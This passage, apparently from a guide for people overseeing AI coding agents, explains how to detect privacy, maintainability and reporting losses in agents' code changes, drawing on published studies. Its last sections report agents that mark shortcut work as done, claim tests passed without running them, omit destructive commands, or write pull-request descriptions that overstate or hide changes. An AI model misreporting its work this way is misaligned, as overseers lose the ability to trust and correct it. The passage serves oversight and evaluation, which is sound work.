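The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) provides definitions that an overseer can apply to code. Three of the principles in its Article 5 matter most here:

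- **Data minimisation:** personal data must be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purpose.
- **Purpose limitation:** an organisation must collect data for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes, and must not use them later in a way that is incompatible with those purposes.
- **Storage limitation:** an organisation must not keep data in a form that identifies people for longer than the purpose requires. The time it keeps them is the retention period.

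Article 25 of the GDPR requires data protection "by design and by default", which means that software should by default process only the personal data needed for each specific purpose. This applies to the amount of data collected, the extent of the processing, the storage period and who can access the data. An overseer can compare all four before and after a change. An increase isn't necessarily illegal, since the request may justify it, but somebody should be able to state the reason.

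### Following each field before and after a change

The comparison has four steps:

1. **Label the personal data.** List the fields that hold information about people, such as names, addresses and order histories. Scanners can help. One called Bearer recognises 122 types of personal data, which Bernbeck and colleagues matched to a standard privacy vocabulary. Only 43 types had an exact match by name. When nine people reviewed the other 79 matches, pairs of reviewers gave the same verdict 72% of the time, so some labels need discussion.
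2. **Trace each field in both versions.** Record every place it goes, including databases, logs, caches, backups, other companies and prompts sent to language models.
3. **Flag what grew.** Look for new destinations, longer retention and wider audiences.
4. **Ask for a purpose.** Each flagged item should be necessary for something that the request or the project's privacy policy mentions.

For the third step, let T_x(*f*, *d*) be the longest time that version *x* keeps field *f* at destination *d*. It is 0 if the field never goes there and infinite if nothing ever deletes it. With *a* as the agent's change and *r* as the previous version, the overseer flags every field and destination for which

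T_a(*f*, *d*) > T_r(*f*, *d*)

This covers longer retention as well as new destinations, where the old value is 0. *Many a Little Makes a Mickle* (Liao and Xing, 2026) points out that developers usually can't control what happens to data that leave their software. When another company receives the data, it is therefore safest to treat the retention time as infinite unless a contract limits it.

A wider audience will show up in the earlier comparison of permissions, as access that only the new version allows.

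Suppose that option B's cache keeps each customer record for 24 hours and that closing an account doesn't clear it. A customer's address would then produce this comparison:

| Customer's address | Old page | Option B | Flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places that store it | Customer database | Customer database and shared cache | New destination |
| When the last copy disappears | When the customer closes the account | Up to 24 hours later | Longer retention |
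| Services that can read it | Accounts and delivery | Accounts, delivery and every service that reads the cache | Wider audience |

The order history doesn't display the address, so none of the three flags has a purpose. The agent could have cached only the list of orders, or chosen option D.

The overseer can trace data in running software by creating a test customer whose address appears nowhere else. The overseer loads the order history in each version and searches the databases, caches, logs and outgoing requests for that address. The overseer then closes the account and searches again. This method misses data that the software has encrypted or converted into another form, and it covers only the parts of the program that the test ran.

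### LINDDUN: a list of what else can go wrong

Privacy can be lost without a new copy of the data or a new reader. LINDDUN, a method from the Belgian university KU Leuven, helps people find other problems by going through seven types of threat. According to The Open University's *Privacy Threat Modeling Frameworks*, it is by far the most widely known method of its kind. The examples below are invented. The last column draws partly on *Privacy Property Graph* (Kunz, Weiss and colleagues, 2023), which sets out which of these threats a program can find by analysing code.

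| Threat | Example in the shop | What code analysis can look for |
|---|---|---|
| Linking | Two services match a customer's purchases by phone number | The same indirect identifier sent or stored repeatedly |
| Identifying | Usage statistics include email addresses | Identifiers that reach a database or another service |
| Non-repudiation | A log proves that a customer bought something embarrassing | Logs and digital signatures tied to a person |
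| Detecting | The sign-up page reveals that an email address has an account | Error messages that depend on a database search |
| Data disclosure | Option B shares addresses with services that don't need them | Unexpected flows of personal data |
| Unawareness | Customers can't view or correct their data | Missing functions for viewing and editing, but not unclear explanations |
| Non-compliance | The shop keeps addresses longer than its policy allows | Flows and storage that break a written rule |

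Security and privacy can conflict over non-repudiation. ISO/IEC 25010 lists it as part of security because a system should be able to prove who did what, but LINDDUN treats it as a privacy threat because people sometimes have good reason to deny an action. An agent that adds a detailed audit log may therefore improve security but reduce privacy.

Checking a whole system for all seven threats takes a long time, but an overseer can save time by checking only the flows that a change adds. NIST, the American standards agency, analyses one flow at a time in an example about laboratory samples. If a technician is known to work on a particular disease, sending them a sample could link the sample to that disease. NIST dismisses the other threats for that flow, partly because the technician has to receive the sample anyway.

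The Open University observes that most companies think mainly of data disclosure and non-compliance. *The Good, the Bad, and the (Un)Usable* (2024), a review of research on the subject, reports that automated tools have much the same focus. A clean result from such a tool is therefore weak evidence that the other five threats are absent.

### What data-flow tools can trace

Most of these tools use taint analysis. Someone lists the sources, where personal data enter the code, and the sinks, where data could be stored or sent elsewhere. The tool then searches for paths from a source to a sink. Its precision is the share of reported flows that are real, and its recall is the share of real flows that it reports. For silent trade-offs, recall matters more, because a false alarm takes some of a reviewer's time while a missed flow may go unnoticed for years.

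*AndroByte* (2025) compares a tracer based on a language model with two conventional tools, FlowDroid and Amandroid, at detecting data leaks in Android apps. Kunz and colleagues tested their own tool on example programs they had written for 22 privacy threats.

| Tool | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| FlowDroid | 85% | 72% |
| Amandroid | 86% | 61% |
| AndroByte, best model | 94% | 75% |
| Kunz and colleagues' tool | 65% | 91% |

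The last row isn't comparable with the others because the test programs were different. Every tool missed some flows, and FlowDroid missed more than a quarter. In *Towards LLM-Enhanced Android Taint Analysis* (2026), the language model Gemini 3 Flash found real leaks that FlowDroid had missed, including one in an app that looked up the source of the data only while running. The study covered few apps, and the model's reliability remained a problem.

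Results also depend heavily on the list of sources and sinks. *PyFlow* (2026) tested several tools on small Python programs with security flaws. Pysa found only 2.5% of the flaws, partly because it had few rules. The test didn't involve personal data, but having too few rules would also weaken a privacy check. If the shop's list of sinks omits the shared cache, the tool will not report option B.

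Tracing can't establish whether a flow is necessary. Ran, Zhang and Tang (2025), in *GDPR-Bench-Android*, give the example of code that reads a phone's device identifier. The same line could be protecting an account or tracking the user without consent. They tested 11 automated methods on 1,951 labelled GDPR violations. The best method's first guess at which article the code violated was right 61.6% of the time when it was given the offending lines. The best result with a whole file was 17.4%. A newer model might do better, but it would still need information about the code's purpose. The shop therefore needs a short record of why it holds each field and which services need it.

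### Privacy failures in generated code

Privacy in generated code has been measured much less than security. Saebo and colleagues tested whether agents followed a written rule about anonymising records, but their test doesn't show what agents do when nobody mentions privacy.

Liao and Xing's study is one of the few to count privacy faults directly. They gave three language models and the coding tool Cursor 30 prompts, each describing an Android app's main features and asking for the complete app. They ran automated checks for ten kinds of data-minimisation fault and inspected the results by hand. The apps from Gemini 2.5 Pro had 46 faults, those from GPT-5.2 and Cursor had 57 each, and those from Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 59.

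| Fault | Number per model or tool, across 30 apps |
|---|---|
| Backing up the app's data without limits | 20–28 |
| Storing account data unencrypted | 3–6 |
| Asking for a permission too early | 4–5 |
| Declaring a permission that the app doesn't use | 2–5 |
| Fetching more fields than needed | 3–5 |
| Writing sensitive data to a log | 2–5 |
| Keeping data with no expiry or clean-up | 1–8 |
| Storing encryption keys insecurely | 2–3 |
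| Sending out more data than needed | 1–2 |
| Handling fingerprints or other biometric data directly | 0 |

Unlimited backups account for 104 of the 219 faults. Android enables backups by default, so the fault is usually a missing setting, which a reviewer who reads only the added lines won't see. Liao and Xing found unlimited backups in 46% of the 9,875 popular apps they analysed, while three of the four generators each left backups unlimited in 28 of 30 apps. These rates aren't directly comparable, because popular apps have usually had years of maintenance, but they give no reason to expect an agent to limit backups more often than the developers whose code it learned from.

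When Liao and Xing added their privacy guidelines to the prompts, the number of faults fell to zero for every model and for Cursor. The models could evidently write the protections but had left them out, as with many of the security flaws in the Last Secure Code Benchmark. The zero probably overstates how well the guidelines worked, because the guidelines and the checks came from the same list of faults, and nobody measured how many other faults the checks missed. Liao and Xing also didn't report whether the apps still worked, so the experiment can't show whether adding the protections reduced functionality. Because the apps were new, the results don't show how often an agent's change makes an existing system less private.

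#### Personal data in logs

Logs can easily expose private data because developers want detail in them and often protect them less carefully than databases. The CWE catalogue lists sensitive information in a log file as CWE-532. *Constitutional Spec-Driven Development* (2026) describes an AI model that wrote a registration function for new customers and copied each password into an audit log for "complete traceability". A security rule caught this. The accepted version left out the password but still logged the customer's email address and phone number, although the customer number logged with them might have been enough. An overseer who checked only the security rule would have concluded that the problem was fully fixed.

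It is unclear how often agents write sensitive information to logs (CWE-532). In the before-and-after scans by Hasan and colleagues, this was the weakness that Claude's accepted pull requests introduced most often, at 4%. But the percentages published for that group are all multiples of four, which suggests that the group had about 25 pull requests and that the 4% was one of them.

Automated review of logging code is also difficult. *Towards Secure Logging* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents 101 real logging problems collected from open-source projects, 11 of which exposed users' private data. Eight older language models classified between 0% and 36% of those 11 correctly, depending on the model and prompt. In some of the misses, the model may have noticed the leak but chosen a neighbouring category.

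The most common problem in the collection was missing or faulty masking of sensitive values. In one case, the database software Apache Hive removed confidential details from queries, but only after it had written the original queries to a log. A search for the masking function would have found it in place, so detecting the leak would have required another check, such as searching the log for a test customer's data.

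#### Separation between customers

Many systems store several customers' data in one database and rely on every query to select the right customer's records. *Context Before Code* (Shuvo, Islam and colleagues, 2026) reports on a small team that used AI to build two such systems. In the first, a platform where organisations run separate projects, early versions of the generated code omitted the project filter from database queries, so one project's users might have been able to read another's documents. The developers added the filters by hand. They found that isolation rules and role checks were usually absent unless the prompt specified them.

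This is one team's experience, with no failure rates and no comparison with code written by people. The team's test is the most useful part for an overseer. They created several organisations and tried to reach one project's data from another, both through the interface and by calling the server directly. The shop could do the same with two test customers after any change to its queries. A test with only one customer can't detect a missing filter, because every record it returns belongs to that customer.

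#### Missing deletion

There is even less evidence on deletion. Liao and Xing counted one to eight retention faults per 30 apps, but they covered only four generators and counted cached files together with more sensitive data. Their checks found explicit clean-up code in only 5.7% of the published apps they analysed, which suggests that agents have few good examples to copy. Much of that code clears caches to save space. Less of it deletes records after a set period, as the messaging app Telegram does with stored fact-checks.

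When an agent's change leaves data undeleted, the cause is usually a new copy that an existing clean-up routine doesn't cover. The shop may already delete a customer's record from its database correctly, and every test of that deletion will still pass after option B. So the overseer has to repeat the deletion test for each new destination that the comparison flagged.

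## Detecting a loss of maintainability

Option C does the shop no harm until a developer changes the database and overlooks the query in the page handler, which could happen next month, in five years or never.

A loss of maintainability therefore takes the longest of the three to show. An overseer can check for the other two on the day a change arrives, by blocking a test account or searching a cache for a test customer's address. To check maintainability, the overseer has to predict from the structure of the code how hard later changes will be, or have someone make a later change and see how it goes. Prediction takes much less effort, but the evidence that it works is weak.

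### What the metrics measure

Most predictions start from four properties of code.

| Property | Meaning | Effect of option C |
|---|---|---|
| Coupling | How much the parts of a program depend on one another | The page handler now depends on the database |
| Duplication | The same or nearly the same code in several places | The handler may repeat a query from the data-access layer |
| Complexity | How hard the code is to follow, often counted as the number of independent paths through a function | Slightly higher in the handler |
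| Architectural smells | Recurring bad patterns in how the parts depend on one another | Probably none |

The usual count of paths is cyclomatic complexity. A function with no branches scores 1, and each "if" or loop adds 1. For architectural smells, Larsen and Moghaddam (2026), in *Mining Architectural Quality Under Agentic AI Adoption*, use four types:

- Cyclic dependency: packages (groups of related files) depend on one another in a circle.
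- Unstable dependency: a package depends on one that is less stable than itself.
- Hub-like dependency: many parts depend on a component that itself depends on many others.
- God component: one oversized package does too many jobs.

The maintainability index combines several measures into one score. A common version is

171 − 5.2 ln *V* − 0.23 *G* − 16.2 ln *L*

where *G* is the cyclomatic complexity, *L* is the number of lines, and *V* is the Halstead volume, a measure of size based on the operators and values in the code. A higher score is better. The formula rewards short, simple code, but it has no term for which module depends on which, so option C would barely change it. It can also miss duplication. If a tool scores each file and takes the average, copying a file that scores above the average raises the result.

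### Making the same follow-up change twice

*Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* measures maintainability directly, with a method called CodeThread. It turns an existing benchmark task into two steps:

1. The researchers delete the contents of certain functions in a real project, keeping their names and inputs. An agent writes them again from a description. The human version is the project's original code.
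2. The same agent then attempts the benchmark's original task, such as fixing a bug, once on the human version and once on its own.

The agent's version must pass every test that the original code passes and must not already solve the second task. Each follow-up change succeeds if it passes the benchmark's tests. Only the author of the starting code differs, so a gap in success rates measures how much harder the agent's code is to build on.

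The researchers took 1,377 tasks from four benchmarks, covering 78 projects and ten programming languages. To compare the models fairly, they used the 406 tasks for which all four had produced an acceptable first version. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

| Model | Follow-up succeeded on human code | Follow-up succeeded on agent code | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 216 | 191 | −6.2 points |
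| GPT-5 | 187 | 187 | 0 |
| GLM 4.7 | 212 | 173 | −9.6 points |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 217 | 192 | −6.2 points |

The average drop was 5.5 points. The largest drop on a single benchmark was 13.1 points, for GLM on SWE-bench Pro, where fixes tend to span several files. GPT-5 had no overall drop, which is hard to reconcile with a general claim that agent code is less maintainable.

The agent attempted each follow-up only once per version, so chance accounts for some of the differences. Across all the tasks each model could use, the two versions led to different results in 454 cases. The human code was the better base in 292 of those cases and the agent code in 162.

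#### Why the metrics explain so little

The researchers then used a statistical model to try to predict which version would win in 405 of these cases of disagreement. The model had 12 features, including four standard measures of size and complexity. For the code from the first step, these four measures had odds ratios between 0.92 and 1.03, where 1 means that a feature makes no difference, and none was close to statistical significance.

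A difference in how the two versions handled bad input or errors was a better predictor. When the agent's first version differed in this way, the odds that only the human version led to success were 1.83 times as high. For example, the human code might raise an error when a value is missing, while the agent's code continues with an empty value and reports nothing. Existing tests miss the difference, which then causes problems for the next change. Easier tasks and larger follow-up edits to the agent's code also predicted that only the human version would lead to success.

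Even so, most of the gap has no known cause. The full statistical model explained only a small part of the pattern (a pseudo-R² of 0.069). A language model classified the changed handling as both remaining in the final code and relating directly to the failed test in only 20.6% of the cases examined.

The experiment's design may also make structural metrics look less useful than they are. People had already chosen the names, inputs and locations of the functions that the agents filled in. The agents had little opportunity to put a query in the wrong module, so the experiment can't show whether measures of coupling would have predicted trouble.

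#### Bad structure or old failures?

A follow-up change can fail because the earlier code is hard to work with or already wrong. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) separated these two causes in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* They built 100 sequences of three real changes from 50 Python projects and ran five coding systems on two models. Each system attempted the second and third changes twice, once starting from the developers' earlier work and once from its own.

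Across 1,996 pairs, the systems' solve rate was 5.6 percentage points lower when they started from their own work. But in 68% of the pairs, that work had already failed hidden tests for an earlier change. In the other 647 pairs, where it had passed them all, the solve rate was only 1.4 points lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.0 points lower to 1.1 points higher.

Most of the harm in this study therefore came from work that hadn't met its original goal, and such work isn't a silent trade-off. CodeThread found a similar gap among versions that all passed their tests, so the two studies don't fully agree. One possible reason is that the median developer change in Pan's sequences touched only one file and 17 lines, which leaves little room for bad structure.

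One of their cases does look like a loss of maintainability. An agent had to make a scheduling library work under Python 3. The developer had defined the renamed Python function once for the whole module, while the agent rewrote only the calls that the task used. The agent solved the next task when it started from the developer's version but failed when it started from its own.

### What builds up over many changes

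Two or three steps may be too few for structural problems to matter. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy et al., 2026) tested 15 models on 36 problems with 196 steps in total. The models wrote each program from scratch and then extended their own code. The instructions described only what each program should do, so the agents chose the structure themselves.

The benchmark tracks two measures. Verbosity is the share of lines that are duplicated or match one of 137 wasteful patterns. Structural erosion is the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most complex functions. Each function *f* has a mass,

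mass(*f*) = complexity(*f*) × √lines(*f*)

and erosion is the mass of all functions with a cyclomatic complexity above 10, divided by the total mass.

Suppose the shop's page handler has a complexity of 20 and 100 lines, for a mass of 200, and ten helper functions have a mass of 10 each. Erosion is 200/300, or 67%. If an agent adds a feature by growing the handler to a complexity of 24 and 121 lines, the handler's mass becomes 264 and erosion rises to 73%. If the agent instead writes two more helpers of mass 10, erosion falls to 63%.

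Erosion rose in 77% of the agents' runs and verbosity in 75.5%. In one program written by Claude Opus 4.7, the main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight steps. The agents' code averaged 0.68 for erosion and 0.44 for verbosity, compared with 0.34 and 0.19 for 473 open-source Python projects. Those projects have had maintainers to tidy them, while the agents' basic instructions did not include a request for tidy code.

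With a prompt that listed bad habits to avoid, GPT 5.5's average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, but the share of steps at which its program passed every test also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. Prompts that asked for better code mostly improved its initial quality, which usually still declined over later steps.

It is less certain that high erosion makes later work harder. In *Conserved amount, negotiable placement*, Sagenschneider (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 make 60 successive changes to the same application in two frameworks. The choice of framework had little effect on total complexity, but it did affect where the complexity was placed. The version with more concentrated complexity did better on all three outcome measures (comprehension, cost and time). Sagenschneider works on the framework that did worse, which makes this result more convincing.

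#### Do better models write worse structure?

*AI-Generated Smells* (Zhu, Tsantalis and Rigby, 2026) argues that more capable models write more bloated and more tightly coupled code. On 90 programming puzzles, the largest Qwen model wrote 11 overlong functions, while Llama 3.3, a smaller model, wrote none and the human solutions contained one. In a second experiment, a team of agents built five applications, each at four levels of detail. Across these 20 programs, the number of architectural smells correlated strongly with the amount of code (rank correlation of 0.94).

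The evidence for bloat is thin, since it rests on a few dozen long functions from five models. Zhu and colleagues also point out that weak models sometimes wrote short functions because they hadn't understood the problem. The evidence on coupling can't be used to compare models, because one model wrote every application. A larger program would also have more smells even if each line were as good as before.

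In SlopCodeBench, GPT 5.5 passed the most steps and had the lowest erosion, but Claude Opus 4.7 had slightly higher erosion than Opus 4.5.

#### Why the Java projects look healthy

Larsen and Moghaddam compared 74 open-source Java projects that had adopted coding agents with 77 similar projects that showed no sign of having done so. They counted the architectural smells in each project every month, from six months before adoption to six months after. They then compared how the counts changed in the two groups over the same months, so that trends common to both would cancel out.

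The number of code smells didn't noticeably change (+1.1%, p = 0.82), while the amount of code grew by 12.8% relative to the other projects. Smells per thousand lines therefore fell by 6.7%, which could be mistaken for an improvement even though the number of smells hadn't fallen. The same problem affects *Does AI-Assisted Development Homogenize Software?* (2026), which reports a slight fall in smell density across three eras of Java and Python projects.

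These results are compatible with SlopCodeBench's because the two studies measure different things. A function can grow from 38 lines to 240 without adding a dependency between packages. Larsen and Moghaddam cite earlier research on 806 projects that adopted the coding tool Cursor, in which code complexity rose by 41% and warnings from static analysis by 30%. They suggest that agents may write more complex code inside modules while respecting the boundaries between them, though nobody has tested this.

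The settings also differ. The Java projects were about six years old on average and had a structure to follow and people who could refuse a change, while the agents in SlopCodeBench started from an empty folder and worked alone. Six months may also be too short for a loss of maintainability to show. The Java estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from an 8% fall in smells to an 11% rise. At the top of that range, smells would have grown almost as fast as the code.

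### When nobody describes the architecture

If an existing structure helps constrain what agents do, removing it should change the results. *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents* (Canedo, 2026) tested this with a new task-management program. The full description divided the program into seven parts, required each service to keep its own data, and let services communicate only by posting events to a shared channel. A second description listed the same features and 25 routes (web addresses) but left out the architecture.

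Claude Sonnet 4.6 built the program three times from each description. A language model judged the results on a scale from 1 to 10.

| | With architecture | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the architecture | 7.67 | 3.00 |
| Obeys the constraints | 8.00 | 3.00 |
| Completeness | 9.00 | 7.00 |
| Code quality | 9.00 | 7.33 |
| Overall | 8.42 | 5.08 |
| Routes present | 100% | 100% |

Without the guidance, the agent never created the event channel and built a program whose parts shared one data store. The program worked, so a functional test would not have detected the difference.

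The drop of 3.34 points overstates the harm, because most of it comes from the first two rows, where the agent loses points for departing from a design it had never seen. The shared store was another unrequested choice, and it may be reasonable for a small program. The fall in code quality is better evidence of harm, although it is based on three programs per description and one judge.

### Checking which modules depend on which

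A dependency rule states which parts of a program may use which others. One of Canedo's rules forbids files in one service from importing files in another. The shop's rule would allow only the data-access layer to import the database library.

A program can enforce such rules by listing every import before and after a change. Let D(*x*) be the set of dependencies in version *x*, each written as a pair (the part that depends, the part it depends on), and let *F* be the set that the rules forbid. For the agent's change *a* and the previous version *r*, the new violations are

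(D(*a*) \ D(*r*)) ∩ *F*

For option C, this set contains only the pair (order-history page, database library). A general search for architectural smells would probably miss it, because one extra import creates neither a circular dependency nor a hub. The shop's own rule works better because it records a decision specific to the shop.

The same list can reveal new circular dependencies. A change creates one if it makes part *u* depend on part *v* when *v* already depends on *u*, directly or through other parts.

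Import rules can miss violations of the intended architecture. Canedo's checker found no violations in the three programs built without architectural guidance, even though they ignored the intended separation of data. In the main experiment, it also found none in 11 of 90 programs that the judge rated 5 or lower out of 10 for obeying the constraints. Some of these programs passed one service to another at startup, so the second could call the first without importing it. But the judge gave another program a 10 even though it contained a forbidden import.

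Option C could go undetected in the same way. The page handler might get an open database connection from the data-access layer and send its own query through it, without any forbidden import. Searching for database commands outside the data-access layer would detect this version.

### Copied code and unrequested refactoring

Duplication is easy to measure before and after a change and seems to be a useful warning. In the SlopCodeBench runs, duplicated code grew by 96%, while the density of the other wasteful patterns grew by only 0.3%. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on generated code, cites a GitClear analysis in which the share of copied lines rose over time and the share of moved, refactored lines fell. The overseer should compare new code with the whole project, because when an agent writes a function that already exists, the original is outside the lines it edited.

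The opposite fault is refactoring, or restructuring code without changing what it does, when the request doesn't need it. *Refactoring Runaway* (Tian, Zhang et al., 2026) describes an agent that was asked to remove three lines of dead code and made 16,881 lines of structural edits across 89 files. Such extremes aren't typical. In 3,691 patches for Java projects, agents mixed refactoring into 21.43% of their fixes, compared with 36.72% for people.

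Refactoring often improves maintainability, so it isn't a fault in itself. But patches that included it were less likely to compile and no more likely to solve the problem. Tools such as RefactoringMiner, which Tian and colleagues used, can list each restructuring in a Java change, and the overseer can then check whether the request needed it. A large unexplained restructuring also makes other losses harder to spot.

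Asking an agent to tidy its own code afterwards is also risky, because the agent may change what the code does. *SWE-NFI* (Xue, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 188 tasks that required improving code without changing its behaviour. The best agent preserved the required behaviour in only 70.0% of its valid attempts. The overseer therefore has to repeat the functional, security and privacy checks after any clean-up.

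### Trying out a follow-up change

Before accepting an important change, the overseer can borrow CodeThread's approach and test the next change. Nobody has evaluated the following procedure for individual changes.

1. **Choose a likely follow-up.** The growth scenarios in the project's utility tree are a good source. Moving the shop to another database would expose option C, while adding a delivery date to the page might not.
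2. **Prepare two versions.** One contains the agent's change, and the other is the previous version or an alternative such as option D. Both should pass all existing tests, because Pan's results show how easily old failures can pass for bad structure.
3. **Give both versions the same request.** Each attempt should start in a new session, so that the agent knows only what the code tells it.
4. **Run the tests for the follow-up and for all earlier work.** Repeat the attempt several times on each version.

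A few repetitions can reveal only large differences. If the follow-up succeeds in nine of ten attempts on option D and three of ten on option C, chance is an unlikely explanation (p = 0.02). But reliably detecting a gap of 5.5 points, the average in CodeThread, would take about 1,300 attempts on each version. GPT 5.5 cost $1.51 per step in SlopCodeBench. At that price, 20 attempts would cost about $30 and 2,600 almost $4,000.

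It therefore makes sense to look at how the attempts went as well as how many succeeded. For option C, the overseer can count the places the agent had to edit and check whether it found the query in the page handler. The amount of computation is less informative, because when Pan's systems solved a task from both starting points, they typically used only about 3% more tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) when starting from their own earlier code.

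A trial by an agent measures how easily agents, not necessarily people, can maintain the code. CodeThread didn't test how well people could build on either version. An agent that searches every file for database commands may find the second query more reliably than a developer who trusts the shop's design. If people will maintain the code, one of them should also attempt the follow-up, or at least trace which files it would change.

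## Comparing the agent's report with its work

The checks on security, privacy and maintainability give an overseer a list of the losses in a change. To find the silent ones, the overseer also needs a list of the losses the agent disclosed.

### Subtracting the disclosures from the losses

Let *L* be the set of losses that the overseer found and *D* the set that the agent disclosed. The silent losses are

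*L* \ *D*

which means everything in *L* that isn't in *D*. Sun and colleagues made this comparison for copied security flaws, which the agents' final messages rarely mentioned.

The reverse difference, *D* \ *L*, is also worth reading because it contains losses that the agent reported but the overseer didn't find. For each one, either the agent was mistaken or the overseer's checks have a gap.

The overseer should finish *L* before reading the report, because a confident report could mislead a human reviewer, just as one misled the model judge in ANCHOR.

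Compiling *D* means reading the pull request's description and the messages attached to its commits, the batches of edits in which an agent saves its work. In *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment*, Pham and Ghaleb (2026) found that agents' commit messages matched the code better than people's did (a median similarity of 0.72 against 0.68, where 1 is a perfect match). But agents were slightly worse at summarising a whole pull request. Their descriptions had a similarity of 0.86 to their own commit messages, compared with 0.88 for people. An agent may therefore mention a drawback in one commit message and leave it out of the description. These scores compare meaning only loosely, so a high score doesn't prove that a description is true.

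Suppose that a single change to the order-history page combines options A, B and C. The comparison might look like this:

| Loss found | What the agent wrote | Type of silence |
|---|---|---|
| A blocked account keeps its access for up to an hour | "Permission results are now cached" | Vague wording |
| Other services can read customers' addresses | Nothing | Omission |
| The page handler queries the database directly | "All database access still goes through the data-access layer" | False claim |

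A false claim is the easiest of these to catch, because the overseer can check it against the code without already suspecting a loss. An omission leaves no sentence to check, so the overseer can detect it only if the loss is already in *L* from an earlier measurement. This method can therefore never find more silent losses than the number of losses found by the earlier checks.

Vague wording is harder to judge. An experienced reviewer might work out from "permission results are now cached" that a blocked account keeps its access, but another reviewer might not. A reasonable test is whether someone who read only that sentence could decide whether to accept the loss. This sentence fails because it mentions neither the hour nor the blocked account.

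### How often descriptions contradict the code

Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, compared descriptions with code in 23,247 pull requests from five agents, all from the AIDev collection. They gave each pull request a similarity score between 0 and 1:

*s* = 0.3 *s*_s + 0.4 *s*_f + 0.3 *s*_t

- *s*_s, scope adequacy, is whether the length of the description suits the amount of code changed.
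- *s*_f, file-type consistency, is whether the agent changed the types of file that the description mentions, such as tests.
- *s*_t, task-type alignment, is whether the wording suits the type of task, such as a bug fix.

File types have the largest weight because they provide the most concrete evidence. Descriptions that scored below 0.61 counted as strongly inconsistent, and there were 406 of these (1.7%).

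Two of the researchers labelled 600 pull requests by hand to test the score. Its precision was 0.74, so about three in four of the descriptions it flagged were clearly wrong. Its recall was 0.55, so it missed almost half of the clearly wrong ones. If both rates held for the whole collection, it would contain about 406 × 0.742 / 0.548 = 550 clearly wrong descriptions, or 2.4%. This estimate is rough because the researchers chose the 600 to cover every agent, task type and range of scores, not to be representative of the collection. They also tried comparing the texts using a language model's numerical representations of meaning, but that method flagged 60% of all pull requests with a precision of 0.08.

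GitHub Copilot wrote 234 of the 406 flagged descriptions, and projects merged only eight of those pull requests. Without Copilot, the share of descriptions flagged falls to 0.8%. Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to look for empty changes and for phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it". This suggests that many of the flagged pull requests were abandoned jobs, which are a nuisance but unlikely to mislead anyone.

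The researchers then sorted 432 partly or wholly inaccurate descriptions into eight types by hand. The three most common correspond roughly to false claims, omissions and vague wording.

| Type | Share of the 432 |
|---|---|
| Claims changes that the agent didn't make | 45.4% |
| Understates the scope by leaving out significant changes | 22.0% |
| Contains generic or unfinished text | 18.8% |
| The other five types together | 13.8% |

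Understated scope is the type of mismatch most relevant to trade-offs. It was the main problem in pull requests that restructured code, at 40.5%, and in those from Cursor, at 52.8%. An overseer has good reason to compare the list of edited files with the description when an agent has restructured code.

Even so, the score would miss a silent trade-off in an otherwise accurate description. Take option A with the description "Added caching to speed up the order history". The sentence is short, but so is the change. It mentions no file type that the agent left alone, and its wording suits the task. If each part of the score runs from 0 to 1, this description can get full marks:

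0.3 × 1 + 0.4 × 1 + 0.3 × 1 = 1

Adding a sentence about blocked accounts couldn't raise the score. If the agent falsely claimed to have added tests, *s*_f could fall to 0 and the total to 0.6, just below the threshold. But a description far too short for its change would still pass with a score of 0.7 if nothing else was wrong. The score is therefore better at detecting false claims about files than omissions.

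The formula also has no term for what the change does to the software. The 1.7% is a rate of visible mismatch between descriptions and edits, and it does not measure how often agents fail to mention a loss of security or privacy.

### Comparing what agents did with what they said

An experimenter can decide beforehand what an honest agent ought to mention. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (Parikh, 2026) describes one such test, the coding atlas. Each agent received a one-line instruction and a small repository, which contained a right way to do the job, a shortcut that made the work look finished, and a hidden check. After each run, a program used counts and lists of fixed phrases to compare the agent's changes on disk with its messages.

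The atlas covers 14 configurations, made up of three products (Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI) and 11 models running in OpenCode. Each configuration went through six scenarios three times, for 252 runs in total.

| Behaviour | Chances per configuration | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the shortcut and reporting the job as done | 12 | Most never did it. Codex and Gemini CLI did it twice. |
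| Going along with a user's false claim without mentioning that the repository contradicted it | 6 | Claude Code, Opus 5, Fable 5 and Kimi K3 never did it. Codex and Gemini 3.5 Flash in OpenCode did it every time. |
| Claiming that tests passed without running any, not mentioning a destructive command, or editing files and saying almost nothing | 18 | Most never did it. Claude Code did it twice and Gemini CLI five times. |

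The result for shortcuts is reassuring, since most agents didn't report unfinished work as done. But twelve runs are too few to rule out occasional false reports. An agent that made a false report in 20% of runs would still have about a 7% chance (0.8¹²) of making none in twelve.

The false claims are closer to a silent trade-off. Suppose a developer at the shop tells the agent that the permission check is left over from an old login system and can be removed, but according to the project's documentation, the check locks out blocked accounts. If the agent removes it without comment, it has done what the developer asked, but the developer has lost a protection because of a mistake the agent could have corrected in one sentence.

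The gap between agents, from none of six replies to all six, is hard to attribute to chance. But Parikh tested only one wording of each situation, and another wording might have divided the agents differently. The software around the model may matter too, so a model's record in one tool may not hold in another. Gemini 3.5 Flash failed to mention the contradiction in three of six replies in Gemini CLI and in all six in OpenCode, although that difference could easily be chance (p = 0.18).

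An overseer can use the same method on ordinary work. If the agent says in its message that all tests pass, the command log should contain a test run with that result after the last edit. If the log contains a command that deletes data, the agent should mention it in the message. These comparisons don't need a language model, and the runs that Parikh paid for by usage cost about two dollars per configuration. A search for fixed phrases will miss unusual wording, so finding no mismatch is weaker evidence than finding one. The comparisons also can't detect a loss like option A's, which leaves no suspicious command in the log.

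### What happens when admissions are costly

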